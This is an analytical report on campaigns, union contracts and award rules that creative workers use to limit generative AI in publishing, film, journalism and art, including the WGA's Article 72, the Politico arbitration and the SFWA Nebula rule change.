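In *PRH Joins Worldwide Coalition Condemning Unlicensed Use of Creative Works* (2024), Penguin Random House announced its support for the October 2024 statement against unlicensed training. That statement's demand would cost AI companies money, whereas the authors' letter would restrict the publisher itself. According to zonamotel's *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI*, recent contracts at Penguin Random House's imprint Knopf allow the company to use AI tools on an author's book for tasks such as indexing and writing book-club questions.

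HarperCollins has expanded its use of AI. Before the letter, it had agreed to license some nonfiction for AI training, reportedly to Microsoft, with the authors' consent. In 2026 its romance imprint Harlequin signed a deal for 40 short drama series made with AI-generated video. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Publishing and Artificial Intelligence* also describes a dispute in late 2025 over Harlequin contracts in France that required translators to edit machine translations instead of translating the text themselves. The letter was addressed to American publishers, so Harlequin broke no promise, but the French contracts are very close to the sixth practice the authors had asked publishers to avoid.

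In October 2026, *Wired* published accounts from Macmillan staff of a company chatbot, launched in 2024 and later phased out, and of an attempt to bring in Google's Gemini. A spokesperson said Macmillan's leadership had not directed anyone to use Gemini in the publishing process. The A.V. Club's *Read This* summarises these accounts.

Friedman reports that an industry-wide survey by trade organisations in 2026 found publishers were using AI more for marketing, metadata and administration. Nothing in these five companies' conduct suggests that the letter slowed this growth, though it may have. Friedman had warned in *Authors ask publishers to stand with them against AI* that the biggest publishers were unlikely to adopt blanket bans.

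Silence is also the safest reply, because any answer gives critics something to attack. After a scandal over a suspected AI novel, Dorn (2026), in *Publishers don’t know how to deal with AI*, asked more than 30 book editors how they handled AI-generated submissions, and none would say. A campaign that asked one publisher to make one pledge by a deadline, backed by a handful of authors ready to leave, would make silence riskier.

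### A silent album and an empty book

In December 2024 the UK government proposed a copyright exception that would let AI companies train on published work unless its owners opted out. On 25 February 2025, as the consultation on the proposal closed, about 1,000 musicians released *Is This What We Want?* in protest. The album consists of recordings made in empty studios and performance spaces. Self-Publishing Advice notes that its twelve track titles form a sentence: "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies."

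The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex organised the album and did the same for writers a year later. *Don't Steal This Book* contains only the names of about 10,000 authors, and its back cover carries much the same sentence as the album, but about books. In *Dynamics of power* (2026), one visitor to the London Book Fair in March 2026 recalls that hundreds of copies were circulating while speakers on panel after panel urged publishers to be open to AI.

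The UK government did retreat. In its March 2026 *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, it dropped the opt-out exception as its preferred option and put off changing copyright law while it gathered more evidence. A data law passed in June 2025 had required ministers to report on copyright and AI. The law did not include a duty, sought by the House of Lords, for AI companies to disclose their training material.

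The musicians and authors therefore got what they literally asked for, at least for the time being. The empty book can't have had much influence, since it appeared about a week before a long official report. The album had more time to have an effect, but it was one of many efforts. The International Publishers Association's *UK creative industries campaign ahead of AI consultation deadline* describes initiatives across several industries that month. The government itself counted only 3% of respondents to the consultation's online questionnaire as supporting its preferred option, which gave ministers good reason to reconsider even without the album.

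The demand was also easy to grant, because the government only had to refrain from passing a law. Musicians gained no licences or payments from it.

### We Are Better Than This

The children's book illustrators Chris Haughton, Simona Ciraolo, Ged Adamson, Benji Davies and Momoko Abe founded the campaign We Are Better Than This. They launched it in June 2026 with a video voiced by the actor Miriam Margolyes. Stash's *Standing Up to Creative Theft With We are Better Than This* lists the Association of Illustrators and the Society of Authors as supporters.

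The campaign's slogan is "Stop the theft!", but its specific demand is in a UK Parliament petition that other creators' organisations had already started. *Protect creators' rights* asks for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, in enough detail for creators to negotiate licences and be paid. Ministers could accept or refuse this demand, and granting it would require them to act.

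The UK government replies to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers a debate at 100,000. The petition on AI and creators' rights opened in April 2026 and had 2,576 signatures in June, when Parallel Parliament's *Protect creators' rights* (2026) projected a final total of 7,203. It passed 10,000 and received a government reply. The illustrators' video may have helped it beat the projection, but so may promotion by the Society of Authors and other groups. ACID, which campaigns against the copying of designs, called for "action, not just a response" in *Government responds to petition on AI to protect creators’ rights*. The petition closed in October.

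No disclosure duty had followed by then. Albanese (2026) reported in *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’* that Anna Ganley, head of the Society of Authors, was still complaining in mid-October of a "vacuum of any meaningful policy from governments".

Even if the campaign succeeded completely, an illustrator's clients could still use image generators. To change that, the campaign would need a second target, such as children's publishers, and a demand about what they commission.

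### Withdrawing an advert or changing a policy

Consumer backlashes often produce faster results than petitions, but the results can be small. In December 2025, McDonald's in the Netherlands released a Christmas advert made with generative AI and took it down within days after viewers mocked it. The company described the episode as a lesson while it explored effective uses of AI, a statement that did not commit it to stop using the technology.

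In November 2024 Coca-Cola remade its well-known Christmas lorry commercial with AI. Artists and many viewers condemned it, but the company did not withdraw it and released another AI-made Christmas advert a year later. Coca-Cola had some reason to think its critics were unrepresentative, because System1, a firm that tests adverts on panels of viewers, had given the 2024 version its highest score.

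A company can withdraw a single item to end bad publicity and still keep the practice that led to it. To tell whether the policy has changed, campaigners have to check the next advert, the next season's covers or the wording of new contracts.

Hachette's withdrawal of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, is an intermediate case. Readers had been voicing suspicions online since May 2025, before Hachette published it. In March 2026 a *New York Times* reporter brought the company evidence that the book appeared to be AI-generated. Later that day, according to the Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, Hachette cancelled the US edition and ended UK sales. Ballard denies writing it with AI and says that someone she hired to edit it used AI. Hachette was enforcing an existing rule that authors' work must be their own, but other authors learned that they could lose a contract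 under it.

Campaigners also need to check that AI was involved. The artist Robert Santora sued Hachette in 2023 over redesigned covers for Sandra Brown's novels, and press coverage focused on AI. But Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) found that his original complaint mentioned AI only once, as a technique the company might have used. Hachette said its own designers had made the covers. A judge dismissed the case because Santora had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his work.

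Protesters have had more success in changing policy at organisations that depend on them. Members can resign from a society and artists can stay away from a convention, but Coca-Cola can easily do without illustrators' goodwill. Ganley spoke of a policy vacuum at the launch of an international charter for the ethical use of generative AI. Members of the Society of Authors objected to the charter, and the Society withdrew about a week later (*Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash*, The Bookseller, 2026). The Nebula Awards and San Diego Comic-Con also reversed AI rules soon after protests by writers and artists.

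### Can a committed minority tip a market?

Campaigners sometimes hope they need to persuade only a quarter of the people in their trade. The figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups and repeatedly paired group members at random. Each pair saw a photograph of a face and tried to type the same name for it, earning money if they matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added activists who always used a different one.

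Activists converted hardly anyone when there were few of them. When they made up about 25% of the group, most of the other players adopted the new name. In one case, a single extra activist made the difference between failure and success.

A simple calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose each player uses whichever name came up more often in her last twelve rounds. Before anyone else has switched, she will switch only if at least seven of those rounds were with activists. The chance of that is about 0.07% when activists are 15% of the group and about 1.4%, roughly twenty times higher, when they are 25%. Each player who switches makes the next switch more likely.

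Sellers in a market with many competitors have much weaker reasons to match each other than the players did. The players lost money whenever they used a different name from their partner, but a cover studio can make money by doing what other studios refuse to do. If 90 out of 100 studios refuse to use AI, the other ten can serve every client who wants a cheap cover, because the software lets them take on so much work. The market would probably split between clients who pay for human work and clients who do not.

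The names players chose between were equally good, but AI may save a client money. Players also met the activists often and always saw which name they used, whereas an advertising executive may never deal with an illustrator who objects to AI and can't see which rivals use it privately. The mechanism would work equally well in reverse, with enthusiastic AI users as the committed minority.

The experiment is a better guide to small communities whose members meet constantly and need each other's approval, such as comics artists who sell at the same conventions. Even there, a campaign shouldn't treat 25% as a target, because the figure comes from one game.

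### Objections to public campaigns

Critics say that signing demands little of people, and this is true of many petitions, which ask for little more than a name and an email address. But the bestselling authors who criticised their publishers in *Wired* insisted on anonymity because they feared retaliation, so a novelist who signs a letter to her own publisher is taking some risk. Turning down a contract would be stronger evidence of commitment, but the 2025 letter did not say that anyone would do so.

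Publicity can also help the target. An AI advert still reaches people who share it in disgust, and a protest that describes AI as unstoppable may have the same weakness as the Petrified Forest sign about how many visitors took wood. The authors' letter runs this risk with its claim that AI has "already sidelined" human narrators. Campaigners can reduce the risk by publicising the studios and publishers that have refused to use AI. But a company that hears no complaints will reasonably assume that nobody minds.

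A third complaint is that campaigns speak for established artists. The letter's first signatories included some of America's bestselling novelists, who can negotiate over AI in their contracts in a way that beginners can't. But money worries extend well beyond them. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* reports a survey in which 86% of authors said AI had already reduced their earnings and 57% said their career was no longer sustainable. People who are losing work were probably more likely to respond, so the true shares may be lower. The letter also made demands on behalf of narrators and publishing staff, most of whom are not famous.

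Newcomers may nevertheless be hurt most when a campaign succeeds. In 2026 Jerry Falade lost a deal with a Macmillan imprint for his first novel, worth more than $2 million, after his agents withdrew their support over AI concerns. Falade says in The Week's *When bots write books* that he used AI only for research, and argues that the cancellation was racially motivated. A famous novelist facing the same suspicion could point to decades of books written before ChatGPT existed.

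## Bargaining over AI in labour contracts

The authors who wrote to America's biggest publishers in 2025 could not have enforced a pledge even if a publisher had made one. A union that wins the same promise for a company's staff can enforce it through a collective agreement, a contract that binds the union and one or more employers for a fixed term.

Unionized writers at a magazine might want an editor to check every AI-generated article before it appears. US law requires their employer to negotiate with the union over pay and working conditions. That duty covers the use of AI to do union members' work, according to *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, published by the NewsGuild, the largest union of American journalists. The law doesn't require the employer to agree, so the union needs leverage, usually a credible threat to strike.

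If the threat works, the two sides write the demand into the contract. They may also require the company to tell the union about a new AI tool before introducing it. If a writer later finds an unchecked AI article on the magazine's website, the writer tells the union, which files a grievance, a formal complaint that the company has broken the contract. If talks don't resolve it, the union can take the case to arbitration, where a neutral third party makes a binding decision. A union that wins still needs a remedy, such as back pay or the removal of the tool.

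By this stage, it hardly matters whether the magazine's managers agree with the writers about AI. But the process can fail at any point, most easily if nobody notices the article.

### What the screenwriters won in 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents American film and television writers in negotiations with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. In 2023, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, the guild demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that AI output not serve as source material, and that nobody train AI on members' work. DLA Piper (2023) reports that the two sides reached a tentative agreement that September, ending a 148-day writers' strike.

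The AI terms are in Article 72 of the contract, which the WGA (2023) published in full. They cover generative AI but not the older kinds of software used for computer-generated imagery and visual effects.

The article begins by establishing that AI is not a person and therefore not a "writer", so nothing it produces counts as "literary material". This definition affects writers' fees and credits, which the contract grants for literary material. A studio therefore can't treat an AI draft as the first version of a script and the human writer as someone who merely improved it.

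Four rules apply when a company gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells her to base a script on it:

- The company must tell her that AI produced the text.
- It can't count the text as assigned material, which would lower her fee.
- It can't count the text as source material when it determines her credit.
- It can't use the text to deny her "separated rights", a group of rights, including payments for sequels, that the contract reserves for writers who originate a story.

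These rules do not cover text that a company has already published. A studio could in theory release an AI-generated novella and then hire someone to adapt it. The companies promised not to use publication to evade the rules, but the guild might struggle to prove a company's motive.

The duty to disclose is also narrower than many writers may think. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members, says companies must disclose whether any material writers receive contains AI-generated text. But Article 72 requires disclosure only of AI text that the writer must use as the basis for her script, so it arguably does not cover a page of AI-generated notes on her second draft.

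Writers accepted restrictions too. A screenwriter needs the company's consent before she uses generative AI, and she must follow its policies. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright. If it agrees, her script counts as literary material and she keeps her pay and credit. The company can't require her to write with a program such as ChatGPT, though it can require her to use one that checks for plagiarism.

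The two sides did not settle whether training AI on writers' scripts is lawful. The guild and some writers reserved the right to claim that it is not, and the studios reserved their own rights. Each company must also meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how the company uses AI and plans to use it.

The guild therefore won most of its second demand, part of its first and very little of its third. Studios can still generate scripts, but they gave up the main saving from doing so. This may work better than a ban, which the guild could have enforced only by finding out what executives were typing into chatbots. The pay rule gives executives less reason to generate scripts in the first place.

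The agreement also sets the same minimum fees for many studios at once. In the earlier example of two illustrators bidding for the same job, each gained by using AI while her rival held back. Studios that sign the WGA contract can't undercut one another by paying less than those fees for work on AI drafts, though they could still lose business to producers who haven't signed.

### Paying a writer who is handed an AI draft

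Article 72 includes the example of a studio that generates a complete screenplay with AI and asks a writer to rewrite it. If a human had written the script, she would receive the rewrite minimum. Because AI generated it, the studio must pay her for a whole screenplay, plus the supplement due to a writer who has no assigned material to work from.

AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) give the minimum rates for May 2026 to May 2027. High-budget films are those that cost at least $5 million.

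| Minimum fee | High-budget film | Low-budget film |
|---|---|---|
| Screenplay, excluding a treatment | $103,822 | $50,448 |
| Supplement for no assigned material | $23,077 | $11,542 |
| **Total for the first writer** | **$126,899** | **$61,990** |
| Ordinary rewrite | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| Difference | $80,747 | $31,717 |

The totals match the minimums for an original screenplay in the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026), so the writer earns at least as much as she would without the AI draft. The studio also owes pension, health and parental-leave contributions worth 27.75% of her fee, which widens the gap on a high-budget film to about $103,000.

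The 2026 contract added a higher minimum of $57,500 for a writer who replaces nearly everything in a high-budget script (a "page-one rewrite"). That is still less than half of what the first writer earns, so studios have some reason to call work on an AI draft a rewrite. Under Article 72 the label shouldn't matter, because there is no earlier script by a person to rewrite.

If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, the second writer gets the ordinary rewrite minimum of $46,152. In television, a writer who turns an AI-generated story into a one-hour network prime-time episode must receive the $47,460 minimum for a story and script, not the $31,225 minimum for a script alone.

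The rule gives less protection to writers paid by the week. The minimum for week-to-week film work is $7,511 a week. If an AI draft shortens a ten-week job to six weeks, the writer's minimum pay falls from $75,110 to $45,066, and nothing in Article 72 seems to make up the difference. The rule removes one large saving for studios, but a studio may still hope that an AI draft will save it time or a later round of revisions.

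There is no public count of how often studios have given writers AI drafts since 2023. The guild asks members to report such cases, but a writer might never learn that an executive had broken the contract by passing off an AI outline as his own.

### Training licences in the 2026 agreement

The guild raised the issue of AI training again in 2026. Its members ratified a new contract on 24 April by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). The contract keeps all the 2023 terms on AI and runs until 1 May 2030.

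The only new AI term concerns licences. Under the memorandum of agreement that the WGA (2026) signed, a company must notify the guild in writing if it grants a licence to train AI on literary material that the contract covers. The licence has to meet several conditions before this duty applies:

- The licence goes to a third party that isn't affiliated with the company.
- The company receives compensation for it.
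- The AI system is commercially available to the public.
- The purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any", and may have to keep what it learns confidential. A studio doesn't have to give notice under this clause if it trains a private model on its own scripts or licenses scripts to an affiliated company. The memorandum sets no deadline for the notice, doesn't require it before the company signs the licence, and doesn't entitle writers to any money.

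The guild's descriptions are easy to misread on the last point. In its guide for members, the guild writes that companies must give written notice, "including any remuneration for writers", which could suggest that the notice itself must cover payment. The WGA (2026) deal summary is closer to the memorandum because it makes payment a subject for the meeting. Both descriptions also mention films and programmes made from scripts, while the clause refers only to literary material. The guild notes in the summary that the memorandum takes precedence wherever the two differ.

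This is a small gain compared with 2023, and the guild's other needs probably explain much of that. Its health fund was in trouble, and the writers used most of their limited leverage on healthcare. The 2026 deal brings in a projected $280 million in new contributions from the companies. The notice should still be useful, because writers need to know about a licence fee before they can demand a share of it.

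### Politico's two AI tools

The best-documented enforcement of an AI clause comes from journalism. The PEN Guild represents more than 200 journalists at the political news company Politico and its sister publication E&E News. The guild's first contract, ratified in 2024, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

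Politico launched two tools without going through this process. Live Summaries posted AI-generated coverage of the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024. Capitol AI Report-Builder, launched in March 2025, produced policy reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers.

NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* describes an AI-generated live summary that used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style rules forbid, and Report-Builder reports that treated the abortion ruling *Roe v. Wade* as still in force. Report-Builder also invented lobbying causes for groups that didn't exist. The union says Politico removed the errors in the summaries without publishing corrections.

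The union began filing grievances in August 2024 and went to arbitration when talks failed. The arbitrator ruled in its favour on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico had given neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain over either tool, and had published both tools' output without human editing. The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output" where accuracy is the baseline.

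*Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reprints the response to staff from Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and editor-in-chief, John Harris. They said they respected the decision and would honour the contract. They also said that the company must adapt quickly and did not "plan on being left behind".

The ruling left the remedy to negotiation, which took another six months. In May 2026 Politico agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) calls this a "resounding final victory". But Aspen Digital (2026), a newsletter on AI and news, reports that Politico called the closure a "business decision", said newer technology had superseded the tools, and planned to develop others.

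Both accounts could be true. Politico may have been happy to give up two ageing products, and the union still got a promise that they won't return. The arbitration probably made a difference, since the closure came out of talks that the ruling had made necessary. But the process took 21 months from the first grievance, so a company could break such a clause and finish a year-long trial of a tool before anyone stopped it.

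The case also shows why the oversight clause matters. Under a notice clause alone, Politico could have waited 60 days, bargained in good faith without reaching agreement, and perhaps launched the same unedited summaries. The human oversight requirement would have applied however much notice the company gave.

Politico was still pursuing AI products in November 2026, when it was testing a service that gives subscribers access to its energy reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. The contract requires notice of such a service only if it materially affects journalists' duties or threatens their jobs. How Politico introduces the next tool that clearly meets either condition will be evidence of whether the arbitration changed its habits.

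### Six kinds of clause

Unions have used six main kinds of AI clause, and most contracts combine several of them.

| Clause | What it requires of the employer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Telling the union before a tool arrives, and usually discussing it | Talks can end without agreement |
| Consent | Getting permission from the worker or the union | A worker may be afraid to refuse |
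| Human oversight | Having a person check what the AI produces | A hurried glance may count as a check |
| Labelling | Telling the audience where AI played a part | AI use can continue under the label |
| No replacement | Not using AI to cut jobs or pay | The employer can give another reason for the cuts |
| Pay | Paying a set fee or sharing licence income | Workers may not know what the licence earned |

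*The New Republic*, a political magazine, agreed to some of the strictest terms. Its union members may use generative AI as a "complementary tool" in editorial work but not as the primary means of creating it. The magazine can't use AI to lay them off, fill vacancies or reduce their pay. Some other contracts let employers eliminate jobs because of AI but require them to offer retraining, a transfer or better severance.

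The media company Ziff Davis accepted a clause requiring it to apply the label "AI-Generated Content" to anything it uses AI to "create, curate, or modify", even in part, in a publication that carries union members' bylines. Read literally, the clause requires the same label for an article that a chatbot wrote and one in which it tidied a paragraph. Readers therefore learn little from the label about how AI was used, and the experiments on disclosure found that they tend to rate work lower when it has an AI label. This gives Ziff Davis a good reason not to use AI for small improvements, so the broad label may suit the union better than a more precise one would.

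A clause on pay is harder to win. Journalists at *The New York Times* have asked for a share of the money the paper earns from licensing. In November 2026, reporters at Reuters were also seeking a share of its income from AI companies (Shah, 2026, *Reuters Sells Its Stories to AI Companies*).

AI clauses are spreading quickly in newsrooms. The first appeared in 2023, including one at the Associated Press. By March 2026, 57 of the NewsGuild's 283 contracts contained language about AI, according to *More complex by the day* (Bauder, 2026). Aspen Digital put the number at 74 by the middle of the year, a rise from 20% to 26% of contracts. These totals give equal weight to strong clauses, such as *The New Republic*'s ban on layoffs, and weaker ones, such as the committee that technology staff at *The New York Times* won after an eight-day strike, which discusses the effects of generative AI twice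 a year.

The NewsGuild has also tried to involve readers in these disputes. In the week it announced the Politico ruling, it launched the News Not Slop campaign, with a petition for safeguards and transparency. The union accepts AI for tasks such as searching thousands of emails but opposes its use for "original work creation". The timing was sensible, because an arbitrator's finding that a well-known publisher had broken its contract supports a petition better than a general fear of AI does.

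### One AI tool under several contracts

The newspaper chain McClatchy has introduced the same AI tool in newsrooms with different contracts, creating something close to a natural experiment. Its "content scaling agent", which runs on Anthropic's model Claude, rewrites reporters' articles for other lengths and audiences. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) describes what happened to the bylines.

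The *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, which had no union at the time, named the reporter on rewritten articles and added "Produced with AI assistance". At the *Sacramento Bee*, where the staff had ratified a contract with AI terms in February 2026, reporters withheld their names. "We don't want it to be done in our name, literally," said Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the *Bee*. The newspaper credited the rewritten articles to an editor or "The Sacramento Bee staff" and disclosed the use of AI.

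The company's position helps show that the contracts caused the difference. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, said the company would put reporters' names on AI-generated articles wherever a union contract didn't prohibit it. In this case, a contract clause changed what readers saw but did not stop the *Bee* from publishing the rewritten articles.

Withholding a byline can also make a reporter look unproductive, which makes the right to refuse less useful. Reporters at the *Idaho Statesman* worry that they will fall behind in page views, which their managers track, if they refuse to put their names on AI versions.

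Unions at the *Miami Herald*, the *Sacramento Bee*, the *Kansas City Star* and the *Idaho Statesman* have filed grievances over the tool, as has the guild that represents several newsrooms in Washington state. They argue that McClatchy broke clauses requiring advance notice of major technological changes. If they win, they will have shown that a union can challenge an AI tool under fairly general language about technology, which would help newsrooms whose contracts have no AI clause.

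The tool has also given journalists a reason to organise. Kristine Sherred, a reporter at the *Tacoma News Tribune*, found a charmless new version of a colleague's feature about a golden retriever that rides in a motorcycle sidecar. Her union later made AI a centrepiece of its contract campaign, according to a report Phillips quotes in *AI, meet CBA*. The *Centre Daily Times* newsroom has since unionised specifically over AI, according to Aspen Digital.

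### Why employers resist fixed terms

Employers' main objection to AI clauses is that AI changes faster than contracts do. Around 150 staff at the investigative news organisation ProPublica walked out for a day in April 2026, in the first strike at a major US news organisation where AI was a central issue. Tyson Evans, an executive there, told Bauder that a multi-year contract was the wrong place to "freeze editorial decisions". ProPublica offered larger severance payments if AI led to layoffs and promised not to make digital replicas of employees' work.

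Evans has a point about rules that name particular tools or tasks. A clause written in 2023 to control chatbots may be a poor fit for software that now carries out a whole research project. The screenwriters' contract lasts until 2030, and nobody knows what a studio's AI will be able to do by then.

The objection is much weaker against a duty to give notice or to have a person check the work, because neither depends on what the technology can do. *The New York Times* already bars its newsroom from using generative AI without human guidance and review. In April 2026 its managers were nevertheless reluctant to put that rule in the union contract, saying they needed flexibility. An employer can change its own policy whenever it likes but needs the union's agreement to change a contract, so the flexibility managers want includes the freedom to drop the rule.

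Some editors also believe that AI will help their newsrooms survive. Chris Quinn, who edits Cleveland's *Plain Dealer*, has some reporters gather facts and quotations, which AI then turns into articles for a human to edit. He defends this as the best use of limited resources, and readers in Cleveland may well get more local news as a result. Quinn's arrangement would satisfy a clause on human oversight, but *The New Republic*'s contract would forbid it. Unions that ask only for oversight will probably see more newsrooms like Quinn's.

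### Artists, musicians and freelancers

Visual artists have gained less from bargaining than screenwriters have. The Animation Guild, which represents artists and writers at Hollywood's animation studios, ratified a contract in December 2024 that provides for notice and consultation when studios ask staff to use generative AI. Studios can still require staff to use it, and some members opposed the deal for that reason. The Writers Guild's contract forbids studios from requiring writers to use AI for writing.

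Bargaining can reach the games industry too, because studios employ many of their artists and designers. Workers on the digital card game *Magic: The Gathering Arena* have sought a vote on unionizing as United Wizards of the Coast. The game's owner, Wizards of the Coast, already tells artists not to use generative AI in finished *Magic* art, but it can change that policy without the workers' agreement. Winning a union vote obliges an employer to negotiate but does not settle any terms, and a first contract often takes more than a year.

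Alongside its 2026 contract talks, the American Federation of Musicians has run a petition and a campaign called Human Made, Human Paid, and has sued record labels. The campaign's name links human authorship with payment, which makes sense when labels are licensing recordings to AI music companies. A label could meet a demand for payment and still sell AI-generated music that competes with the players whose recordings trained the model.

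Most novelists and illustrators have no employer to bargain with. US law protects collective bargaining only for employees, and freelancers who jointly set their prices risk breaking competition law. Screenwriters are unusual among writers because studios generally hire them as employees, even for a single script. A magazine can also agree to a strict AI clause with its staff and then buy an AI-assisted cover from a freelancer outside the contract.

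Even employees lose some protection when a contract expires. US employers must generally keep most terms in place while they negotiate a new agreement, but the duty to arbitrate new disputes usually lapses. The union also has to win its AI clauses again, and it may need its leverage for something else, as the screenwriters did in 2026.

Freelancers can still borrow wording from labour contracts. An illustrator could insist on her full fee for an original illustration when a client sends her an AI-generated picture to paint over, much as a screenwriter receives the first writer's fee for reworking an AI draft. But she would be negotiating alone, and the client could hire someone who charges only for the retouching.

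## Writing AI rules for prizes, conventions, publishers and art buyers

An organisation that many creators want to please can set terms for all of them at once, whereas a freelance illustrator has to negotiate with each client alone. A prize can attach conditions about AI to places on its shortlist, a convention to its wall space and tables, and a publisher or games company to its commissions. None of them needs a union's agreement to add these conditions or to drop them.

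A prize or convention that bans AI use adds the ban to its eligibility rules and rejects work that breaks it. A publisher or art buyer puts the ban in its commissioning terms, so an artist who uses AI breaches the contract and may lose the fee. A professional association puts it in a code of conduct, but can usually punish members only by excluding them from its own awards and events.

### What a rule has to settle

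If a notice reads only "no AI art", whoever receives the first complaint has to decide which uses count as AI art, at what stage of the work, who must declare them, who judges a breach and what happens after one.

The *Generative AI Policy* (2023) of the Society of Children's Book Writers and Illustrators (SCBWI) opposed text-prompted generative AI in every aspect of making children's books. In September 2026 the society added a procedure to the policy. Members may not use generative AI to "generate, rewrite, illustrate, or alter any portion" of work they submit for its awards, grants, showcases or critiques, or display in its online bookshop and gallery. Everyone who submits work must tick a box confirming that they have followed this rule. This is self-attestation, a creator's own declaration that an organisation accepts without independent checking.

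The society can ask finalists for sketches, drafts, revision histories or layered image files, and can disqualify anyone who fails to provide reasonable evidence. A panel from its advisory council judges suspected cases without using AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine produced a text or image. The society can also take back an award. Checking only finalists saves labour, because if 2,000 people enter and 20 reach the final, the panel has to examine material from at most 20 people.

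The code is less clear about early stages of work. Its list of forbidden acts includes using AI to make or change words or pictures, but not asking a chatbot for story ideas. An illustrator who got her idea from a chatbot and then drew every line herself could probably tick the box honestly, although the society opposed this use of AI in an older statement.

Rules can also be hard to apply to work that audiences never see. Judges at the Independent Games Festival took a hard line against any generative AI in games considered for its awards. The developer House House then disclosed that it had used AI to fix bugs late in the development of *Big Walk*. *We are unprepared to contend with AI in tabletop* (Carter, 2026) reports that the argument that followed produced no consensus about which uses of AI are acceptable.

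### The Nebula Awards change their rule in a day

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), whose members choose the nominees and winners of the Nebula Awards, noted in its *Current Statement on AI/ML Use* (2023) that there were no widely accepted definitions of AI-written or AI-assisted work. It urged publishers to state their terms clearly and forgive mistakes made in good faith.

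On 19 December 2025, when nominations were already arriving, SFWA's president, Kate Ristau, announced in *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025) a rule excluding works "wholly written" with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Authors who had used an LLM at any point in the writing process could still compete, but had to disclose it when they accepted a nomination, and the final ballot would tell voters how they had used it. The vice-president, Anthony Eichenlaub, used the phrase "Trust the voters" to sum up the board's general approach to rules.

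Many members were furious. *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules to allow partial LLM usage* (Sanford, 2025) sets out the case against the rule, written by one of those members, Jason Sanford. He argued that an AI-assisted finalist would take a human author's place on the ballot even if nobody voted for it to win. A person could also have an LLM write a whole story, then change a few words so that it qualified as only partly LLM-written. Sanford doubted that any such story would be good enough to reach the ballot. His main objection was that SFWA was making AI use look legitimate.

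A few minutes after Sanford's column appeared, SFWA emailed members a new version, which the board had adopted in two votes. Ristau (2025), in *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards*, put the old and new texts side by side. They differ as follows:

| Work | First text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM wrote all of it | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| An LLM wrote part of it | Eligible; the author discloses this and voters decide | Ineligible |
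| The author used an LLM at any point in the writing process | Eligible; the author discloses this and voters decide | The author discloses this and SFWA disqualifies the work |

On 22 December the board apologised. SFWA said it had meant to inform voters about the many forms of LLM in use but had "actually made things worse". It kept the amended rule and opened a survey about AI in creative writing, which had received 1,930 responses by 9 February 2026.

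The timing was unfair to some authors. Under SFWA's *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules*, the board should try to avoid changes during nominations or voting, though some may be unavoidable. The amended rule also covered works published throughout 2025, which their authors had finished before either version existed.

The duty to disclose has the same wording in both texts, but an author's disclosure informed voters under the first and ends her candidacy under the second. Friedman (2025), in *Nebula Awards prohibit LLM use at any point during the writing process*, calls this "punitive transparency" and argues that it invites writers to lie if they think nobody can detect their AI use.

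### Four test cases

Members then asked for help applying the rule, according to SFWA's *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026). In February 2026, SFWA published examples in its *Advocacy Corner* (2026). An LLM may not create "any draft language" or transform a writer's language, for instance by changing its tone. Spellcheckers, editing tools that follow fixed rules, database searches and most accessibility tools are generally acceptable. The table shows how the amended rule and these examples apply to four writers.

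| What the writer used | Amended rule, read literally | With the February examples |
|---|---|---|
| A grammar checker | Disqualified if it runs on an LLM | Acceptable if it follows fixed rules; disqualified if an LLM rewrites sentences |
| An AI summary above her search results | Disqualified if research is part of the writing process | Unclear, probably acceptable |
| A chatbot for brainstorming | Probably disqualified | Unclear |
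| One paragraph that AI wrote | Disqualified | Disqualified |

The first writer could still be in doubt if her checker uses an LLM only to point out a missing comma, because such a checker isn't a fixed-rule tool and doesn't clearly transform her language. The second writer can argue that she was only searching, especially if she took her facts from the pages the summary linked to.

Brainstorming is the hardest case because it depends on what "the writing process" includes. One answer in SFWA's survey described brainstorming and research as parts of a writer's workflow that are "not the writing itself", but a writing process seems to include planning. A novelist who took a plot twist from a chatbot but wrote every sentence herself should expect trouble if she discloses it, and would be wise to ask SFWA before accepting a nomination.

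The fourth writer can't make her story eligible by rewriting the paragraph, because the ban covers drafts. All four writers could have competed under the first wording of the rule.

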